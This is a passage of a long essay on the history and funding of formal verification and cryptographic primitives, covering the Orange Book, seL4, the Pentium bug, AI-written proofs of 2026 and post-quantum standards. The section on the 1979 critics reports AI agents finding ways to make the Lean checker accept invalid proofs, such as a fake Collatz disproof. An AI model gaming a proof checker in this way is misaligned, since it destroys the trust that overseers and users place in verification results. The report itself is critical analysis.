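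The proofs went slowly. A team at the research institute SRI started on a "Provably Secure Operating System" in 1973, and seven years later suggested that "Provably" might be changed to "Potentially". Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel but never finished. In 1982 the Pentagon cancelled Autodin II, a network that was supposed to use a verified kernel, after it fell two and a half years behind schedule.

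### The Orange Book

The government had expected to commission its own secure systems, but by then, under Stephen Walker, the official who made verification a priority, it had begun to prepare criteria for grading commercial products. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) dates the resulting Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover, to August 1983. MacKenzie and Pottinger date the definitive version to 1985. The table gives the main requirement added at each class and the number of completed product evaluations, summed from Lipner's yearly figures.

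| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Tighter access control, with a record of users' actions | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A documented formal model of security | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, using approved tools, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

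Even A1 required only a proof about the design. Early drafts included a further class, A2, that required a proof about the code, but the final version left it out. Experience on one project suggested that highly trained specialists could verify two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading provers, called the compromise "nonsense", because nothing guaranteed that the running program matched the proven design. Their objection had merit, since at the System Development Corporation the programmers on one project got so far ahead that the proof team ended up deriving its specification from their code. But Peter Neumann of SRI thought that proving code was pointless if the design was wrong, and that by the time anyone had finished, the manufacturer would be selling a version three or four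 releases later.

The first system to get an A1 rating, Honeywell's SCOMP, sold fewer than thirty copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered formally verifying a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 per cent to the market it could reach with B3, so the company settled for B3.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer manufacturer, made the most ambitious commercial attempt, a security kernel for its VAX computers. It conceived the kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 statements, and the developers never completed its top-level formal specification, though they were confident of an A1 rating. Customers started full trials only in late 1989. By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations.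 The kernel also did not support Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers. Export rules would probably have blocked many sales, even to NATO allies. Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

Government buyers often asked for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waived it, because a less secure product was cheaper and more modern. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their data than about levels of secrecy. In the late 1980s the evaluators turned to promoting the modest C2 class, with the slogan "C2 by '92", and the number of evaluations rose. That probably helped make basic access controls standard, though Lipner doubts whether manufacturers needed the push. In the late 1990s, people looking for security holes found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. An international scheme replaced the Orange Book at the end of that decade.

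Lipner concludes that the programme did more harm than good and diverted researchers into dead ends. He is hardly neutral, having worked on the early research, reviewed the Orange Book, and cancelled the VAX kernel as a manager at Digital. But MacKenzie and Pottinger give much the same account of why the market failed. They also report a more basic objection to the definition of security. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary system that answers every request by downgrading everything in it to the lowest level of secrecy. He claimed that one could prove Bell and LaPadula's theorem for this system, although it protects nothing. Whether this refutes their model is disputed, but it shows how much the value of a proof depends on the specification.

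Lack of need only partly explains this failure. The Air Force had a real need, but it was one customer, and other buyers wouldn't share the cost. Slow proofs and a shortage of good tools and trained people explain more. Proving a design took so long that the product was out of date when it reached the market.

The government did pay for tools, but then hindered their use. It required the developers of approved provers to convert them to run on Multics, an older shared operating system, just as researchers were moving to their own machines. It also put the provers under export controls. Walker later complained that the agency responsible was killing the technologies it should have been promoting.

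### Why hardware was different

Chip designers took up formal verification much sooner. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Five entries were missing from a table that the chip used for division. Most users would never have noticed, but after a public outcry Intel offered to replace every faulty chip and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

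Engineers couldn't correct a division circuit in chips they had already sold, as they could a program, so an error was far more expensive than in most software. Arithmetic also had a good specification, because a 1985 industry standard defined the exact result a division should give. Since a circuit has a fixed number of parts, each either on or off, researchers had been able to develop methods that check all its possible states with much less human help than a program needs.

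In 1995, before AMD's competing K5 chip went on sale, Moore and two colleagues proved its division procedure correct. They used ACL2, a descendant of the Boyer–Moore prover that SRI had used in its military-funded security work. For the Core i7, launched in 2008, Intel made proof its main check on the part of the chip that carries out instructions, and dropped conventional coverage-based testing there. The verification took about twenty person-years.

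The Pentium bug was only part of the reason formal verification spread, because the tools had been improving for a decade. But the case fits De Millo and colleagues' argument surprisingly well. They did not object to proofs of algorithms with short, stable specifications, and division is one of those algorithms.

### The price of seL4

The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, according to System Knowledge's *seL4 verification*. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel, gives a figure of about 25 for the design, documentation, programming and proof together. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers about 7,500. The proof runs to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C in the kernel.

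At 220 working days a year, twenty person-years for seL4's 7,500 lines comes to 1.7 verified lines per person per day, slightly worse than the two to six that specialists managed in the 1980s. The comparison understates the achievement, since seL4's developers also had to invent new methods and tools, and they proved far more about the kernel's behaviour. Still, after a quarter of a century of research, verified code remained far too expensive for most uses. At 1.7 lines a day, a million-line program would take more than 2,500 person-years.

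The team responded by verifying only the kernel and using it to isolate the rest of the software. DARPA tried this on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. In 2013, professional attackers working for DARPA showed that they could crash the original version or send it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers then divided its mission software into compartments on top of seL4 and ran the untrusted camera software in one of them. In a test flight in February 2017, the attackers had full control of the camera's compartment but could not get out of it to affect the flight.

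*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* presents this as proof that the approach works on real systems at low cost. The test was demanding because the attackers had all the code and documentation, and formal-methods experts did little of the rebuilding. But it covered only one aircraft, and the team that made the kernel wrote the article. The approach also works only where keeping components apart is enough to make a system safe. If the helicopter had needed the camera software to fly, isolating that software would not have helped.

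### Cutting the team in 2021

Four years after that flight, CSIRO, the Australian national science agency that had taken over NICTA's work, decided to disband the seL4 group. A CSIRO spokesperson told iTnews, in *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* (2021), that formal methods was a mature area "now well supported outside the organisation". According to Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*, chief executive Larry Marshall told a Senate hearing that it was hard to build an industry on the software because it was open source, and that a company to exploit it was "not really feasible in Australia". He added that CSIRO's priority was now artificial intelligence.

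Gernot Heiser, who had founded the group, replied in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021) on his blog, microkerneldude. He compared CSIRO's view to declaring the combustion engine a solved problem as soon as it could power a car. The team had not yet verified seL4 for multicore processors, which by then were in almost every computer. It was also working on timing leaks, a form of the covert channel that designers in the 1970s had failed to eliminate. The US Air Force was partly funding that work, and CSIRO returned the money, which was an unusual step.

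Heiser had an interest in saying there was more to do, but the list is specific, and the team's earlier papers had already named timing leaks as a gap. CSIRO's claim about outside support looks weaker, because a non-profit foundation for seL4 had existed for about a year and the team still needed a rescue within two weeks.

Marshall's commercial argument was stronger on its own terms. In the early 2000s, before seL4 existed, the developers of an earlier kernel sold it to the chip company Qualcomm for a one-off fee. It went into two billion mobile devices, and Australia got no royalties. But enabling research often mainly benefits other people, so a funder that insists on a local company will tend to reject it even when it is very useful. The lack of a local company is a poor reason to call such research finished.

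The move to AI was an odd reason to drop this team. Heiser's post quotes an engineer at a self-driving car company who said that AI is safe to use only if the system underneath it is trustworthy. Within a few years, AI also began writing the kind of proof that had made verification so expensive.

The University of New South Wales agreed to pay for the team until the end of 2021. In iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* (2021), Heiser was fairly confident of finding money for the following year. But more than half of the team had left in the previous year, taking some "really strong skills" with them.

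## What changed for formal verification when AI began to write code and proofs?

When CSIRO broke up the seL4 team in 2021, proving most programs correct still cost far more than living with their bugs. In *Prediction*, a December 2025 blog post, Kleppmann argued that AI was about to reverse this and bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

Language models had become fairly good at writing proof scripts, the instructions that a proof assistant follows and checks. Their tendency to make things up does little harm here, because the proof assistant rejects any step that doesn't follow and the model can try again. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expected verification to become fully automatic within a few years. He also expected more demand for it, because AI was writing ordinary code too, and he would rather have a proof that the code was correct than a human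 review of it. He thought the remaining difficulties would be writing the specifications and, finally, persuading engineers that methods they had long ignored had become practical.

At the time, the models still needed expert guidance. An engineer at Galois, a formal methods company, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could finish many complex proof steps alone but needed a "project manager" to guide it through the whole job. Category Labs, a blockchain software developer, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a proof that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. The company later guessed that AI agents could do more than 95 per cent of that proof, but it had not tried using them for it.

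AI also finds flaws in existing software. Kleppmann's post didn't mention this, but it soon became a more urgent reason to want proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the premise that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the standard defences no longer suffice. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* similarly argues for proving that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch the next one. Both companies gain if customers agree, since Anthropic sells the models and Galois sells the verification. But the bugs that turned up in Anthropic's own study suggest that they are right.

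### Turning tests into specifications

Anthropic carried out that study with Theorem, a formal-methods company, and published it in October 2026. They worked on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which automatically feed a program random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library.

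A fuzz test contains most of a specification, though it wasn't written as one, because it implies that the program should finish normally on any input. The researchers automatically converted the tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proved property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB.

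Fuzzing can't come close to that coverage. There are about 18 quintillion eight-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than half a million years to test them all.

Like the later seL4 proofs, these cover the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years. They are also very long for the programs they cover. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Earlier projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive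 Inference* (2026). Since one line of code usually compiles to several instructions, the difference per line of code is even larger. Nobody will read proofs this long, but they can still be trusted if the checker is sound and the statement they prove is the right one.

Along the way Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such errors because the proof can't be completed where the property being proved is false.

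The guarantee only rules out crashes, so a library that decoded every photograph as a black square would satisfy it. The proofs also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests don't call. Claude did prove something stronger about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, by showing that it conforms to the published standard for the format. In that case, as with division on the Pentium, a definition of the correct answer already existed.

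The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, but most PCs and servers use x86. The same library compiled for x86 is a different program and needs a different proof. A week after the study appeared, the security firm Zellic announced what it believes is the first published proof covering a whole x86 program running on Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is much harder to model.

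### Has verification gone mainstream?

Alperen Keles, who writes about software testing, looked back on the same twelve months in November 2026. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, concludes that AI has made formal verification mainstream, and points to the growing number of start-ups and to the prominent software developers who now discuss it. This is better evidence of interest than of use. (The post also credits Claude with a billion lines of proof in the Anthropic project, more than five times the reported figure.)

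One of those developers is Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. He asked Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model to formalise part of the company's own software, and got sixteen sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Customers hire their company, Runtime Verification, to answer that question, but the distinction is fair, because a team can use formal methods to find bugs without ever finishing a proof.

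Whole programs are still difficult for AI agents. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module software projects with specifications that people had prepared. The best agent fully solved 27 of them and proved none of the specifications for the hardest projects. Agents have improved since those results in August, but the test is more realistic than a set of short exercises.

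So Kleppmann's predictions about cost and demand came true sooner than he expected. It is much less clear whether ordinary engineers now prove the programs they ship. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further than he did and argues that verification is no longer an overhead, because code written at AI speed is unusable without machine checking. This can only be true where someone has stated what the code should do.

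### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The most striking demonstrations so far are in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages that relied on much earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalise it, which means rewriting every step so that a computer can check it.

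In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof that dozens of Claude agents had written between 7 and 17 August. It has about 13 million lines of Lean, the proof assistant that Buzzard's project also uses. People wrote none of the Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally suggested priorities. Lean and two independent checkers accepted the proof.

Claude's first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researchers then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so that many agents could work in parallel. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early.

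Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timeline useful for estimating lead times. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish a major component, a theorem of Barry Mazur's. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

The run used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model writes), so it was not cheap. A smaller experiment suggests that others could afford less ambitious projects. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used agents on three ordinary consumer subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes.

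### Who had paid for Lean

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, largely for software verification. Mathematicians adopted it, and from 2017 a community of mostly academics and students built Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems. Much of this was volunteer work, so in practice universities paid for it through salaries and studentships. Charitable foundations later funded a non-profit organisation to develop Lean, and a British research council funds Buzzard's project. Rocq, the proof assistant that Anthropic and Theorem used for software, began in the 1980s as Coq at Inria, the French national computing institute.

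The Fermat proof builds on Mathlib throughout. Its opening argument follows a plan from Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and another Lean project on the same theorem.

The finished proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, a library that took its community nine years to write. The agents wrote more than a million lines a day, or the equivalent of the whole library about every two days. Measured only in lines, having Mathlib available therefore saved them about two days of writing.

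Line count is a poor measure of what the community contributed, however. Mathlib is compact and general, while the agents' proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept. The library also gave models a large body of good Lean to learn from, and it contained definitions that people had already examined and used. Anthropic could confirm by computer that its theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nobody had to wonder whether Claude had proved something subtly different.

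Proof checkers mattered most, because 13 million lines of machine-written argument would be worthless without one. AI now does much of the proof writing that specialists spent decades learning to do by hand, while the tools for checking proofs and the agreed definitions have become more valuable. For funders, the warning is that a dormant field's tools and definitions will keep their value better than its manual skills.

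### Proved, but what?

Even a perfect checker confirms only that a program meets its stated requirements. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limitation matters. They used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, in which programmers can attach postconditions to code.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7. With no postcondition, Dafny can still accept it, because the program finishes and does nothing illegal. Dafny also accepts it with a postcondition that only requires the result to be zero or more, and the incorrect code then has a certificate that looks impressive.

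Vempaty and colleagues' first experiment reproduced a method that another group had published in 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a program in Dafny, the verifier checked it, and software translated it into Python. They ran each of 164 short programming problems ten times. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 5.3 per cent of those had any postcondition, and 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a separately written specification. That last figure was 2.7 and 2.3 per cent on two harder sets of problems.

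The gap is less serious than it looks. The worked example in the original method's prompt has no postcondition, and the model probably copied it. A good postcondition also fails the experiment's strictest test if it doesn't mention the separate specification. But the experiment does show that "99 per cent verified" means very little without knowing what the verifier checked.

In the second, more worrying experiment, the researchers used their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification, and translated the resulting programs into Rust, another programming language. Of 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of problems, 124 (11.5 per cent) still failed hidden tests. On a set of competition problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation or faulty tests rather than bad specifications, but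 it isn't possible to tell how many from the totals.

Vempaty and colleagues then applied stricter checks to the 1,316 competition programs that were verified and had also passed the hidden tests. One check turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 programs, or 41 per cent, passed all the checks. Code can evidently work even when the statement it was verified against is too weak or otherwise wrong. All these results come from one model, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the percentages will have changed.

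People write faulty specifications too. The Vero benchmark lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code is wrong, and this exposed mistakes while Ye and colleagues were preparing it. AI can therefore help find specifications that contradict themselves or the code, but a consistent specification that describes the wrong behavior is harder to catch.

### Languages, machines and gaps

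A proof about a program also requires an exact account of the language or machine that runs it, which often doesn't exist. Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, has a reference manual but no precise definition. In practice, the behavior of CPython, the standard program for running Python, serves as the definition.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the result. By November they had more than 613,000 lines of Lean and had covered 16 per cent of CPython. The work also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

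This method produces a faithful description of what CPython does, including its mistakes. Somebody still has to decide which behaviour is intended, and for a language with millions of users that takes some negotiation.

Other problems arise in code that a proof does not cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside the program.

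*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a similar case in SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a program correctly. Its developers had announced a project to verify all its core components in Lean, but the proofs established properties of only certain parts, and the system as a whole still had a bug.

Sometimes the parts of a proof exist but nobody has joined them. Runtime Verification worked on a known flaw in Linux, in which one pass through some data counts the items and a second pass writes them to memory. If the count is too low, the second pass writes past the memory set aside for it. The company proved that the count is never too low in its version, but the theorem about the whole component still depends on four unproved steps. The company disclosed this, though a less careful one could easily have claimed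 that it had "verified the fix".

### The 1979 critics return

In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton renewed the attack on program verification that they had made in 1979 with Alan Perlis, who died in 1990. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) responds to OpenAI's release, the month before, of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton object on three grounds, which they call specification, regress and utility.

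They argue that specifying a problem formally can change it without anyone noticing. Their example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0 because it has a hole. Euler had assumed that solids have no holes, but he lacked the concepts to say so. Mathematicians needed about a hundred years to settle on the right definition. An AI system that gets a definition slightly wrong can produce a valid proof of a different theorem.

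The regress is the question of who checks the checker. DeMillo and Lipton report that during the summer of 2026, AI agents found ways to make Lean accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, one of the two outside checkers for the Fermat proof, also missed the errors.

This is a real drawback of using AI, because mathematicians who make honest mistakes rarely stumble on a flaw in the checker, whereas an agent that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may well find one. But once the developers fix such a flaw, a computer can recheck every old proof. There is no comparable repair for a human proof that nobody has read. The danger is also smaller for Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved, than for a new result whose proof nobody has read. DeMillo and Lipton add that OpenAI withdrew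 or revised several manuscripts because of errors, but they don't say that any of these were among the 162 that Lean had checked.

Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if correct, because mathematicians value proofs for the ideas they can take from them. That is a serious point about mathematics, and Anthropic itself says that formal proofs should not replace readable ones. It has much less force for software, because nobody hopes to gain insight from a proof that an image decoder doesn't crash.

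*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) partly answers the whole critique by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. It argues that they were right that people accept a theorem through a social process, but wrong about where that process would end up, because by 2026 people trusted the proof checker's verdict and asked instead whether the formal statement meant what it should. This somewhat overstates the checker's reliability, given the flaws found that summer, but it describes the change well.

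*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that no amount of automation can remove the need for a person to judge whether a formal statement captures an informal question. A computer can only compare formal things, so someone would first have to write the question down formally, and the same doubt would then apply to the new version.

The argument is sound, but it leaves out how much judging there is to do, which varies enormously. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state. The 239 no-crash proofs share one short requirement and one model of a processor, so an hour spent checking that model benefits all of them. The old reply about shared proof checkers therefore extends to shared specifications. It doesn't help with something like the French railway's payroll, whose 3,000 pay rates are useless to anyone else and may change next month.

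Funders could sensibly start with widely used software whose requirements many programs share. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends a similar approach as its lower-risk option, which is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified versions. It also recommends more benchmarks for writing specifications, so that researchers can measure whether AI is improving at this task.

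## Which cryptographic primitives were ready when they were needed?

Formal verification had an eager customer within a few years of its invention, but it was too expensive for most uses. By contrast, some of the best-known inventions in cryptography more or less worked from the start, but nobody needed them until later.

A *cryptographic primitive* is a basic building block of secure systems, such as a signature scheme or a hash function. Primitives are good examples of enabling research because hardly anybody wants one for its own sake. The time before they are needed also has an unusual advantage, because other researchers can spend it trying to break them.

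### Public-key cryptography waits for the web

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, which usually meant a meeting or a courier. Each pair needed its own key, so a thousand people who all wanted to write to one another privately needed 499,500 keys.

In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed giving each person two keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so a thousand people need only a thousand pairs. The owner can also use the private key to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. British government cryptographers had already found the idea in secret. Diffie and Hellman had a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line, but no complete scheme.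 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found one in 1977, named RSA after their initials.

RSA works even with tiny numbers. Multiplying the primes 3 and 11 gives 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. To encrypt the number 4, a sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The owner of the private key raises 31 to the seventh power, again keeps the remainder, and gets 4 back. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers too large for anyone to factor.

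Diffie and Hellman expected a market for strong cryptography, and they begin their paper by noting that cheap hardware would make it affordable for cash dispensers and computer terminals. But the public only began to use it in large numbers in 1995, after a dormant period of about eighteen years, when Netscape's web browser included SSL. In this protocol, the browser and a website use public-key cryptography to agree on a temporary key, then encrypt everything else with a faster, ordinary cipher.

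The technological shift was the web. Before it, few people had any reason to send a credit card number to a stranger's computer, and the US academic internet's backbone restricted commercial traffic until the early 1990s. RSA was also very slow on the home computers of the early 1980s. A browser also has to know whose public key it has received. Loren Kohnfelder, an MIT undergraduate, proposed signed certificates for this purpose in 1978, but a standard format came only in 1988, and VeriSign, the first company to sell certificates to websites on a large scale, opened in 1995. A patent covered RSA in the United States until 2000, and American export rules forced Netscape to weaken the encryption in the browsers it sold abroad.

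The wait for online commerce helped by giving researchers time to find weaknesses in early public-key schemes. In 1978 Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle published a scheme based on a puzzle about packing a knapsack. It ran much faster than RSA, but Shamir broke it in 1982. If shops had gone online in 1980, some of them would surely have chosen the faster scheme. RSA also turned out weaker than its inventors had thought. In 1977 they offered $100 to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit number, and they expected this to take quadrillions of years. About 600 volunteers factored the number in 1994, shortly before Netscape's designers had to choose their key lengths.

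### A signature made from hashes

A rival to RSA appeared within two years of it and relied on much simpler ingredients. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, here 32 bytes (256 bits). Computing the hash is easy, but if the function is good, nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given hash.

Leslie Lamport, who in 1979 was also arguing with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis about program proofs, published a signature scheme that year which needs nothing else. With modern hash lengths, it works like this:

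1. The signer picks 256 pairs of random 32-byte secrets, hashes all 512 of them and publishes the hashes. These are the public key, and they take up 16 KB.
2. To sign a document, the signer hashes it, which gives 256 bits. For each bit, the signer reveals one secret from the matching pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The 256 revealed secrets are the signature, which takes up 8 KB.
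3. Anyone checking the signature hashes the document too, hashes each revealed secret, and compares the results with the right half of the public key.

A forger who wants to sign a different document needs secrets that the signer has not revealed, and can't get them from the published hashes. But the key is safe for only one document, because each further signature reveals more secrets. After five signatures, on average only about 16 of the 256 pairs still contain a hidden secret. A forger could then use a computer to try roughly 65,000 (2¹⁶) rewordings of a document almost instantly, and expect to find one whose signature needs none of the hidden secrets.

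A 16-kilobyte public key for each signature is impractical, and Merkle found the remedy in the same year. Suppose the signer has four public keys, A, B, C and D. The signer hashes each key, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results together. The signer has to publish only this final 32-byte hash, called the root. To show that C belongs under the root, the signer supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker then computes the remaining hashes and checks that the last one matches the root.

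With four keys, each signature needs two of these helper hashes. With 1,024 keys it needs ten, and with a million it needs twenty. For 1,024 keys, the root replaces 16 MB of public keys. Each signature now contains 8 KB of secrets, the 16 KB public key they belong to, and 320 bytes of helper hashes, about 24 KB in total. Later designers shrank signatures considerably.

The scheme was known, correct and practical for a few purposes, but RSA was still better. A typical RSA signature of the 1980s took up 64 bytes, and its owner could sign any number of documents with the same key. Halving the length of the hashes cut a Lamport signature to 2 KB, but a modem sending 300 bits a second would still have needed nearly a minute to send it, compared with two seconds for an RSA signature. The signer also had to keep track of which one-time keys were already used. Someone who restored a computer from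 an old backup might use a key twice, which would help a forger. RSA could also encrypt, while hash-based signatures could only sign.

### A reason to want the worse scheme

In 1994, Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their length, so longer keys would give little protection. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) note that the same holds for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, a more compact alternative to RSA. Shor's method also breaks Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, so such a computer would defeat nearly all the public-key cryptography in use.

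Shor's algorithm depends on a repeating structure in the arithmetic of the systems it breaks, and a good hash function has no known structure of this kind. The best general quantum search method would reduce 2²⁵⁶ attempts to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. Lamport's hash-based scheme, though clumsy, had therefore become valuable as insurance against quantum computers.

Lattice cryptography, the other main kind of insurance, began at about this time. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions, finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is very hard. Miklós Ajtai of IBM showed in 1996 that for certain lattice problems, solving randomly chosen cases is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of a related problem. Keys are chosen at random, so cryptography needs problems that are hard in random cases, not just occasionally. In 2005 Oded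 Regev gave the subject a more convenient form, called learning with errors. Suppose two secret numbers, x and y, satisfy 2x + 7y = 41 and 4x + y = 17. School algebra gives x = 3 and y = 5. Now suppose each total might be off by one or two. With hundreds of unknowns, and arithmetic that keeps only remainders, the usual algebra magnifies these small errors until the answer is lost.

No quantum computer posed a threat yet, so work on post-quantum cryptography stayed with small academic groups, who held their first conference on it in 2006. The first strong sign of demand came in 2015, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it would move to quantum-resistant schemes. It also advised partners who had not yet adopted its existing recommended algorithms not to spend much on doing so, which Koblitz and Menezes found puzzling.

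The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidates in December 2016, accepted 69 into its first round, and published three finished standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, rely on lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, builds on the work of Lamport and Merkle. It arranges an enormous number of keys in layers of trees and picks among them unpredictably for each signature, so the signer no longer has to remember which ones have been used.

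The table compares sizes in bytes, using the smallest version of each new standard.

| Signature scheme | Depends on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport's, for one document | Hash function | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| SLH-DSA | Hash function | 32 | 7,856 |
| ML-DSA | Lattice problem | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | Factoring | about 256 | 256 |

Hash-based signatures lay dormant for at least 45 years before the standard, and most software still doesn't use them. Lattice-based cryptography lay dormant for 19 years if counted from Regev's paper, or 28 if counted from Ajtai's.

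More money could not have shortened the nearly eight years of standardisation much, because their main purpose was to give people time to attack the candidates. Several candidates failed. In 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM broke one version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, which had also reached the late rounds, in about an hour. Rainbow dated from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, but an older scheme is safer only if skilled people have spent the intervening years attacking it.

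### Proofs without secrets, and dates without clocks

The next two methods waited for a customer that neither governments nor cryptographers had planned for.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *zero-knowledge proofs* in 1985, after conferences had rejected earlier versions of the paper. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, even though the balls look identical to them. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they changed places. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The friend already knows whether they swapped the balls, so they learn from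 your answers only that you can tell the balls apart, and not which colour each one is.

Within a year or so, other researchers showed how to prove any statement of a very broad class in this way, and how to replace the exchange of questions with a single message. Some smart cards used simple versions for identification, but proving that a whole computation was correct took far too much computing. By the early 1990s theorists knew that very short proofs of long computations were possible, but no computer could have produced one in a reasonable time. Like Shannon's algebra in its first decade, the method required too many resources to be practical. In 2013, researchers at Microsoft and IBM built Pinocchio, a system whose 288-byte proofs a computer could check in about a hundredth of a second, though producing them was still slow.

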